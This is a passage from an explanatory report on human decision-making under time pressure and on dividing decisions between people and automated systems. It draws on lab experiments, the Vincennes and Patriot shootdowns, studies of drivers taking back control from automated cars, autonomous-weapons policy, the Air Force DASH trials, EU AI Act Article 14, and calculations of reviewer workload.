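| 1 point a second | 88% | 87% |
| 2 points a second | 78% | 76% |

The students worked faster under pressure. In the first experiment, the time between seeing the relevant information and treating the runner fell from 12.7 seconds at the slowest rate of decline to 7.8 at the fastest, and their doses were no less accurate. They lost more runners mainly because they started asking questions too late. In the first experiment, they began at about the same fitness level however fast the runner was declining. In the second, they began earlier when the decline was faster, but not early enough.

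Some of the other collapses happened because students asked the runner how she felt instead of measuring her fitness. Asking took 2 seconds and measuring took 4, but she only reported symptoms once her fitness had fallen below about 60, so students who asked before then got a falsely reassuring answer.

*Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1994) reports a later experiment on whether people who are short of time stop diagnosing and just try treatments. Kerstholt designed the task so that trying treatments was the better strategy. Half the declines in fitness were false alarms, and the rest had one of three causes, each with its own treatment. In computer simulations, giving the treatments one after another and watching the fitness graph earned more than asking about symptoms first, at every speed she tested.

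Forty students then did the task. Half had 25 seconds between full fitness and collapse, and the other half had 8.3. Each student worked at only one speed and could have adopted the best strategy for it. In both groups, students treated first about half the time and asked for information first about half the time. Time pressure made them start sooner and think faster, but it did not make them more likely to act before seeking information.

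Training didn't change the strategy either. Some students practised for 15 minutes without seeing how their choices affected their earnings, while others practised for 30 minutes with a running total. Everyone started with 100 guilders, and the first group finished with an average of 84 and the second with 97. The second group more often began with the most informative question and took less time to choose a treatment. They also seemed to combine symptoms better under pressure, but that result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Because this group had both more practice and more feedback, we can't tell which helped.

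Designers therefore shouldn't expect operators to work out under pressure that they ought to act first. If immediate action is best, designers have to write it into the procedure and staff have to rehearse it. This applies only where a wrong action does little harm and can be reversed. In Kerstholt's task, a wrong treatment cost one guilder and took a few seconds, but an operator who opens the wrong valve may not be able to try again.

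### Coping with delay

The students who played fire chief for Brehmer and Nählinder had to allow for the fire's growth while their units travelled. People in Brehmer's earlier experiments had learned to do this, but had considerable trouble when orders took effect late or reports arrived late. The new experiments tested whether people learn how long things take or just follow a rule of thumb.

In the first experiment, ten students dealt with 28 fires each. If the units were still at the base when a fire started, a nearby fire needed one unit and a distant fire needed four. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They had spread almost all their units across the map before each fire began, which made the distances to the fires more similar.

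In the second experiment, 40 other students were not allowed to do this. In the first moments of a fire, they sent no more units to a distant fire than to a nearby one. With practice, they sent more units to both. The most successful students were those who sent the most units at once.

The students in the second experiment lost their base in 84 of 800 trials, compared with 2 of 280 in the first. Spreading units out in advance probably accounts for much of the difference, but the experiments also differed in wind conditions and simulation speed. The paper compares spreading units out to placing fire stations so that a crew can reach any address in a city within a set time.

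People in these experiments understood that they had to respond quickly and in force, but they did not work out the numbers. A control room can give operators the numbers by displaying how old each reading is and how long the last order will take to have an effect. It can also position equipment beforehand so that operators don't have to estimate the delay.

Practice can reduce the harm from delays. In *Scuba Diving Simulator*, a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University, Dalkıran (2006) had people control a diver's depth in a simulation that ran continuously. Delays in the diver's response and in the depth reading both significantly affected performance, but the gap between games with and without delays shrank as players practised. The speed of the game also affected most measures of performance.

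More surprisingly, Dalkıran found that players who could pause the game did not do significantly better than those who could not, and that real scuba divers did not do significantly better than people who had never dived. The pause comparison involved only about six or seven players on each side, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The result for divers is plausible because they learn from the feel of the water and their own breathing, which a screen leaves out. Experience with a real system may not carry over to a remote display of it.

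### Practising slowly first

In *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments* (2004), Gonzalez tested whether people who will work at a high tempo should also train at that tempo. Participants ran a simulated water purification plant, moving water through a network of tanks to meet a series of deadlines. They could run only a few pumps at once, so opening one often meant closing another.

One group practised at a slow pace, while the other practised at the fast pace throughout and completed more runs. When both groups ran the plant at the fast pace, the group that had practised slowly did better.

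A likely explanation is that people at a slow pace have time to see what each decision leads to, while at a fast pace the next decision is due before they have connected the last result with its cause. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since feedback helps little when people have no time to take it in.

The finding comes from one laboratory task with people new to it. It does not show that experienced operators should train slowly, or how long the slow phase should last. Staff still need practice at full speed, partly because some cues, such as how quickly a pressure reading normally climbs, exist only at that speed. Times recorded during slow practice also can't be used to estimate the time needed in a real emergency.

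### How perceived time changes control

Erik Hollnagel, a researcher in human reliability, argued that the time people think they have affects how they work, as well as the time they actually have. In *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (1998), he distinguished four control modes and gave a range for the probability that an action fails in each.

| Mode | How the person chooses the next action | Probability of failure |
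|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Almost at random, with little or no thought; panic is the extreme case | 0.1 to 1 |
| Opportunistic | By reacting to whatever stands out at the moment, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Tactical | By following a known procedure or plan | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Strategic | By looking further ahead and weighing wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

Suppose an operator is in tactical control, working through a procedure for a falling tank level. A second alarm sounds, and the operator feels there is no longer time to finish the checks. They skip to the reading that looks worst and open a valve. If this doesn't work, they have a new problem and even less time, and may start trying controls almost at random. If it does, the level steadies, and the operator feels less rushed and can return to the procedure.

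In Hollnagel's model, a person's control mode depends on perceived time, the outcome of the last action, and the number of goals the person is pursuing. For example, if an operator is handling two alarms while a tank empties, a colleague who takes over one alarm can help the operator regain control, even if the tank empties just as fast.

People can underestimate or overestimate how much time they have. An operator with ten minutes left may rush because several alarms are sounding. Many of Kerstholt's students made the opposite mistake and were still asking sensible questions when the runner collapsed. A display of the estimated time remaining could help in both cases, if the estimate is reliable.

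People can decide quickly without losing control. Klein's fire commanders mostly decided within a minute, but they still had a plan and knew what to expect from it, which is closer to tactical than to opportunistic control. Hollnagel's probability ranges are very wide and overlap, so they are more useful for thinking about how control deteriorates than for predicting error rates.

### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

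The crew of the *Vincennes* had to identify an approaching aircraft while their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, carrying 290 people to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), reconstructed the events from the ship's recordings and interviews with the crew. The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time, and all but the last two are approximate.

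| Time | On the *Vincennes* | The airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 06:43 | The ship opens fire on the gunboats | On the ground |
| 06:47 | Radar detects an aircraft 47 nautical miles away | Takes off |
| 06:49 | The crew starts sending radio warnings | Climbing |
| 06:50 | Crew members report an F-14 fighter | Climbing |
| 06:51 | The captain tells his superiors that he intends to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | Climbing |
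| 06:53 | An officer reports that the aircraft is descending and speeding up | Still climbing |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the key that allows the missiles to fire | Still climbing |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit the aircraft 8 miles from the ship | At 13,500 feet; everyone on board dies |

The captain decided to fire seven minutes after the aircraft took off. According to Fogarty, he had seen it as a possible threat for only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time. During those minutes he was also directing the surface battle. He let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles while the crew repeated the warnings.

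The crew had reason to expect an attack because they were in combat and intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. An operator then read a military identification code that matched an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airport while the airliner flew away. The airliner's approach and radio silence then seemed to confirm the identification.

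In Klein's terms, the crew had matched the situation to a familiar type, an attacking fighter, but they did not properly test what that match implied. They would have expected an attacker to descend towards the ship, and an officer reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's own system recorded a steady climb. Someone could have checked the altitude on a console in a few seconds. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged this, but the assessment did not change.

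Fogarty attributed the altitude reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit their expectations. Klein suggested another explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998). The ship's system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen the altitude of the US aircraft instead of the airliner's. If so, the main fault was in how the system identified its tracks, and training people to question their assumptions would have helped only if it had led them to check the number.

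The nearby frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not using a fighter's radar. Evidence against the F-14 identification was therefore available before the missiles were launched. The captain of the *Sides* was not directing a gun battle at the time, so his judgment doesn't show that he was the better decision maker.

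### What the Navy changed in training

The disaster led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The programme redesigned displays, but much of its work was on training. Researchers wrote exercises around planned events, such as an aircraft whose identification code contradicted its behaviour, and decided in advance what would count as a good response. Instructors could then assess how a team had reached its decision as well as whether the outcome was good.

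After an exercise, the team reviewed its own performance under four headings: exchanging information, communicating clearly, backing each other up, and showing initiative and leadership. The instructor guided the discussion instead of judging the team's performance. In a review of this kind, the crew of the *Vincennes* would have asked who had read the altitude, from which display, and whether anyone had checked it.

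When the tempo rose, teams also learned to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and their leaders learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, tested this with naval officers in simulated combat. The trained teams performed better than they had before training and better than a control group.

Another part of the programme addressed the danger of fixing on a wrong assessment. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, who describe the training in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), taught officers to treat an assessment as a story, look for evidence that did not fit, and ask what they would have to assume to explain that evidence away. In one exercise, the instructor said that an infallible crystal ball had shown the assessment to be wrong, and the officers had to explain how that could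 be.

Officers can't question their assessment of every contact at a high tempo. Cohen and colleagues therefore taught them to ask first whether a mistake would be serious, whether something about the situation was unusual, and whether there was time to wait. If any answer was no, officers were to act on what they recognised. If all three were yes, they were to keep questioning the assessment until waiting became too risky. In the researchers' tests, trained officers identified more evidence that conflicted with their assessments.

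In stress training, trainees first learned how stress affects people, then practised skills for handling it, and finally worked under increasingly realistic pressure. This sequence is compatible with Gonzalez's finding about slow practice, but the research did not test pace separately.

Researchers measured most of these benefits in classrooms and simulators. Comparable incidents at sea were too rare to show whether the training prevents another shootdown like that by the *Vincennes*.

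### What to train

An organisation that relies on fast human decisions can start with the cases operators must recognise. Operators need to practise on the instruments they will use, with the same delays and some of the same false readings, and to find out promptly whether they were right. For rare emergencies, simulation is usually the only way to get enough repetitions. It may also be the only practice for operators whose automation handles most routine events.

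Each rehearsed case should come with a test that could prove it wrong. For the fire officer at the plastics factory, smoke that did not turn white within a minute meant the fire was somewhere else. For an approaching aircraft, the test might be whether it is descending, as an attacker should be, with one named person reading its altitude and track number aloud from the console. Some exercises should begin like a familiar case and then depart from it. If every alarm in training turns out to be the expected fault, staff learn that they never need to check.

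New staff can practise slowly at first, until they can explain what their actions did and why. Trainers can then raise the speed in steps to the real tempo and add distractions. Gonzalez's experiment supports this order for beginners, but an organisation should check it on its own system by comparing groups trained slowly and groups trained fast, with both tested at full speed.

Training also has to cover when to stop investigating. Kerstholt's rule of fixed checks would have prevented every collapse of the simulated runner, but the students' own timing did not. Operators can rehearse a similar rule for a real process, in which they start investigating at one set reading and, at another, act on the best information they have.

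## Dividing decisions between people and machines by speed

Training can shorten the time people need, but it will never let an operator diagnose a short circuit in a tenth of a second. Anyone setting up oversight therefore has to choose which decisions people will make during an event and which they will make in advance by setting limits for a machine. They can rule out arrangements that need more time than is available, then choose among the rest partly by whether people can undo the action.

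### Matching the role to the time available

The table gives the most active human role that is realistic in each time window.

| Time available | Human role that can work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Preset limits | Relays on a high-voltage line detect a short circuit and open the breakers, typically in about a tenth of a second |
| Up to about 30 seconds | Preset limits, with a person deciding beforehand when to switch the system on | The Phalanx gun on warships finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself |
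| About 30 seconds to a few minutes | Watching with power to intervene, if the person is alert and has one simple thing to check | A Patriot air defence battery in automatic mode |
| A few minutes to an hour | Approval | Air traffic software flags conflicts between flight paths up to 20 minutes ahead, and a controller decides whether to change a route |
| Hours | Full deliberation | Staff at London's Thames Barrier forecast dangerous tides up to 36 hours ahead and decide whether to close the gates |

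The boundaries are approximate, and they assume someone is already at the controls with only one event to handle. For a particular system, the NRC's timeline is a better guide, provided the analyst looks at slow crews as well as typical ones. The crew in the earlier example needed a median of 8 minutes, with a spread of 0.5. If 15 minutes are available, that crew will be late about one time in ten. Reducing that to one time in a hundred would require a window of about 26 minutes.

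Engineers can spend weeks calculating the current at which a relay should open a breaker, but they are deciding about a whole category of events, and nobody checks each event as it happens.

A large system usually needs several of these roles at once. On a power grid, relays act within milliseconds, while planners decide hours ahead which power stations to start. Problems arise when a task is assigned to the wrong role, as when Spanish operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand during a voltage rise that lasted seconds.

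The same machine can also fit more than one row. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its US maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. An inspector therefore has to look at how an organisation uses a system as well as what the system can do.

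### Whether people can undo the action

Lightning causes many short circuits on overhead lines, and most of these faults disappear once the current stops. Grid companies therefore fit equipment that reconnects a line automatically, often within a second of disconnecting it. The equipment sometimes reconnects a line that is still faulty. Unlike a missile strike on an aircraft, this mistake can be corrected, and the equipment usually disconnects the line again before a person could have reacted.

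An action is reversible in practice only if someone can notice the mistake and undo it before lasting harm occurs. A bank's fraud software may block a card payment in under a second, and the customer can usually get the block lifted by calling the bank. But if the customer is trying to pay for urgent medical treatment abroad, the block may do harm that the bank can't undo.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too, since a missile that nobody intercepts will also kill people. The designer has to compare the two errors. Out of every 100 alarms, let q be the number in which waiting for a person allows real harm to happen, at a cost of L each. Let e be the number in which a person would have stopped a wrong action, each of which costs W. Letting the machine act alone is better if

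q × L > e × W

If q is 10 and e is 2, the machine should act alone unless a wrong action does more than five times as much harm as a late one. Reconnecting a power line is well within this limit. Firing at an unidentified aircraft is much harder to judge, because a ship's crew may die if it fires too late, and an airliner's passengers may die if it fires by mistake.

Only errors the reviewer would catch count towards e. If a reviewer approves everything, e is zero, and the approval step adds delay without adding safety.

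| | People can undo the action | People cannot undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| People can finish in time | The machine may act while people watch or check afterwards | A person approves each action |
| People cannot finish in time | Preset limits, with checks afterwards | Narrow preset limits if doing nothing would be worse; otherwise the machine should not act until people have found a way to gain time |

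### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Designers often offer the on-the-loop role as a compromise, because the machine acts at its own speed and a person can still stop it. This works only if the person completes all four steps of oversight before the machine's action takes effect.

The Patriot is a US air defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles with little human input. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

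On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew fired. They had about one minute to decide, according to the 2004 report of the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry.

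The board also found faults in the way the US Army had set up the battery:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms.

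If the crew had waited, the board thought, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

This crew gave the order to fire, so they were formally in the loop. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command found that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready after a false missile track appeared. He had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

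The two crews had different roles, but both depended on the computer to identify what they were looking at. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedures as largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training.

The panel also pointed out how rare real targets were. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If the system had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would have been false. When real targets are this rare, even a system that classifies aircraft very accurately can be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach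 the crew.

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes linking the human role to the software's confidence: immediate action on high-confidence identifications, human review of medium-confidence ones, and more information gathering when confidence is low. This would at least make allied units react consistently, but it does not protect against high-confidence mistakes or consider whether an action can be undone. A military that adopts such thresholds could set them higher for irreversible actions and check them against the proportion of past alarms that were real.

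### How long drivers take to resume control

Car makers face the same problem when a car that has been driving itself asks the driver to take over. This handover is easier to study than air defence because researchers can repeat it in a driving simulator.

Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). The simulated car drove itself at 70 miles an hour and occasionally prompted the driver to take over. There was no hazard, so drivers could take as long as they liked. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the average takeover times from 129 studies, many of which involved a hazard.

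| Source | Typical takeover time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Stanton, drivers with nothing else to do | Median 4.6 seconds | 2.0 to 25.7 seconds |
| Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who were reading | Median 6.1 seconds | 3.2 to 21.0 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues, averages from 129 studies | Mean 2.7 seconds | 0.7 to 19.8 seconds |

At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Individual drivers differ more than the last row shows, because each figure in it is an average for a group.

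Some of the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study may have been in no hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner in urgent situations, and later if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. But faster takeovers are not necessarily better. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given 5 seconds reacted sooner, but generally made worse decisions and checked their surroundings less.

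A driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet be in full control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. If the time required includes the time until the car is stable, as the NRC's method would suggest, most published takeover times are too short.

Like crews in a nuclear simulator, these drivers expected something to happen, so drivers on a real motorway may notice a warning later. But a real danger might make them react faster.

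UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, normally for at least 10 seconds, and then to begin stopping if nobody has taken control. This is safer than handing over control at a fixed moment, because if the driver is slow to respond, the car stops instead of continuing with nobody steering. A stopped car on a motorway is still a hazard, but usually a smaller one than a moving car that nobody is steering.

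### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why more automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator still has to handle the rare and difficult cases and watch the machine.

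Bainbridge thought that people would be bad at both parts of this job. People's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can watch for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Checking the machine's decisions is difficult too. If engineers chose a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

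Taking over from an automated system depends on skills that fade without use. Operators who once ran a plant by hand can rely on that experience for some years after it is automated, but the next generation won't have it. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time for this, and the situation is probably abnormal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because operators so rarely need to step in.

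The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 fits this argument closely. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing 228 people. France's accident investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The pilots had more time than the Patriot crews but never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

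Experiments suggest that some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. If this applies elsewhere, drills that test only whether operators can work the controls will miss these larger problems.

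More recently, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The comparison covered only a few months before and after AI arrived, so any loss of skill would have been quick.

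An on-the-loop supervisor's power to intervene is unlikely to help in an event that lasts a minute if the supervisor has not done the task by hand for years and has no information except what the machine provides. Regular manual operation can preserve some of the skill, and an independent sensor gives the supervisor something to check the machine against.

### The dispute over machine speed

Military writers disagree about whether any human step would make forces too slow. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses Boyd's cycle to argue that it would. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, the cycle can't run faster than that person. If both sides' machines need one second for everything else, and a person on one side takes 20 seconds to decide, the side without a person completes 21 cycles in the time the other takes for one.

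The article's strongest evidence comes from cyberattacks. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. A defender who has a person review every repair may finish after the attack.

On the battlefield, keeping a person in the decision also requires a working radio link. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that jamming, terrain or distance can cut a drone off from its operator, making it useless if it needs the link to fly and fire. CSIS adds that caution has risks too, because Russia is already learning from systems it uses in Ukraine. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that China, Russia,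 North Korea and Iran aim to replace people in battlefield decisions.

Supporters of this view can also use the evidence on human oversight against their critics. If a reviewer has no time to check a target, removing the reviewer saves time with little loss of protection. Keeping the reviewer may even do harm by convincing commanders that someone has checked the target.

Those who want to keep human judgement reply that a fast strike on the wrong target can do more harm than the time saved was worth. An article in War on the Rocks bases this case on British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. In the article's example, an enemy commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is also in secret contact with a group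 exploring a ceasefire, and he then prepares to leave. Software can estimate the civilian casualties and the chance of finding him again, but there is no formula for how much a possible ceasefire is worth to a government.

A mistaken strike can also drive away allies or start a wider war. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that in October 2026 Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that faster operations and opaque AI raise the risk of unintended escalation. Scharre adds that a software flaw, unlike a tired soldier's single mistake, can affect every weapon that runs the software before anyone discovers it.

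When one team acts quickly, it can even waste time overall. Kreps imagines two allied teams that get the same intelligence but use different software settings. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for a human review. Together they miss part of the window for the strike, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel.

Weapons that select a target without a person are already in use. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose the specific target, apparently propane tanks. The case supports the claim that one side will do without human selection, but it gives no evidence that doing so wins battles. It also does not show that an operator would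 have spared the civilians, since people had already chosen a petrol station.

The two sides agree most about defence against incoming missiles, where people can't act in time and doing nothing may be fatal, and least about planned strikes. A bunker will still be there in an hour, so the pressure to approve a strike on it within a minute usually comes from the attacker's own schedule. A mobile launcher, however, may be gone within the hour. The strength of the case for machine speed therefore depends on the target, and an average strike rate doesn't show which targets require it.

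Cyber defence doesn't settle the argument about lethal force either, because defenders can usually reconnect a computer that software has isolated by mistake. The Cipher Brief acknowledges this and calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions. Where human review has become a formality, it recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its scope until people can properly review its decisions, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

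Researchers at the US National Defense University look for a middle position. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, suggests moving authority between in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, give sensing, analysis and execution to machines within limits that people set, but keep the decision for a person because they consider handing it over "an unacceptable exchange".

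Both proposals have practical problems. Changing roles during a battle is itself a handover, with delays like those of drivers taking over from automated cars. A person who makes only the final decision depends on the machine's assessment of the situation, as the Patriot crews did.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested how much time AI can save in planning. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, six companies and one military team built software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

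In DASH 2, the software had to match weapons to targets that others had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. The department described the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90. At 70 per cent, a set of 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

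DASH 3 tested complete courses of action, such as plans for a strike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account.

| DASH 3 | Time to produce plans | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's result, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' results. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks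 and data they knew. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material beforehand so that its software could read it.

The comparison therefore shows that software can beat people working on unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data, but not how the same tools would compare with an experienced crew on a routine task. The organisers also introduced the weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures, because the simulation could not fully represent it. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

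For human oversight, the most important missing figure is the time people need to check a machine's plan. If checking each plan takes 5 minutes, a commander who checks one has an answer after about 6 minutes instead of 19. Checking three brings the total to about 16 minutes, which removes most of the time saved. The published DASH 3 figures also don't show how often people would have noticed the invalid plans.

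Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output) in DASH 3. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other, unnamed recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. It may be referring to an experiment that Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described in September 2025. Claude said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans were not viable. He concluded that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

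### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or ask for more input.

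The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgement can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official repeated the Pentagon's claim that a person has always been in the loop. The directive does not support that claim if it means that a person approves each action.

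Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts several categories, one of them because of speed. This exemption covers systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets, not people. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to test that supervision carefully. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't regulate the field where The Cipher Brief finds the greatest pressure for machine speed.

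On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

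Congress may also legislate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating the final bill in late November.

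Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply and in road traffic management. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and most of its duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

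As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is working abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

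Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of this. A provider could install a working override button that nobody could press in time. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but regulators have not yet had to apply it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as the operation of power grids, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

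## Keeping the number of decisions within what people can review

The time margin describes a single event. Even if each event leaves plenty of time for review, reviews can come too late when events arrive faster than people can deal with them, because the reviewers are still busy with earlier ones. Anyone setting up oversight therefore also has to compare the amount of incoming review work with the number of people who can do it.

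### Calculating the load

The load is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming items take up:

load = (items arriving per hour × hours needed per item) ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose a system sends 18 items an hour to two reviewers, and each item takes one reviewer 5 minutes, or one-twelfth of an hour. The load is 18 × 1/12 ÷ 2 = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

If the load is above 1, the backlog grows as long as items keep arriving at that rate. A reviewer who can finish 12 items an hour but receives 15 falls behind by 3 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 24 items are waiting, which is two more hours of work. At a load of exactly 1, the backlog also grows without end if items arrive irregularly, because the reviewer loses time in quiet spells and can't make it up in busy ones.

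People still have to wait when the load is below 1. The simplest model of a queue with one reviewer assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and that the reviewer takes items in the order they came. The average wait before a review starts is then

wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

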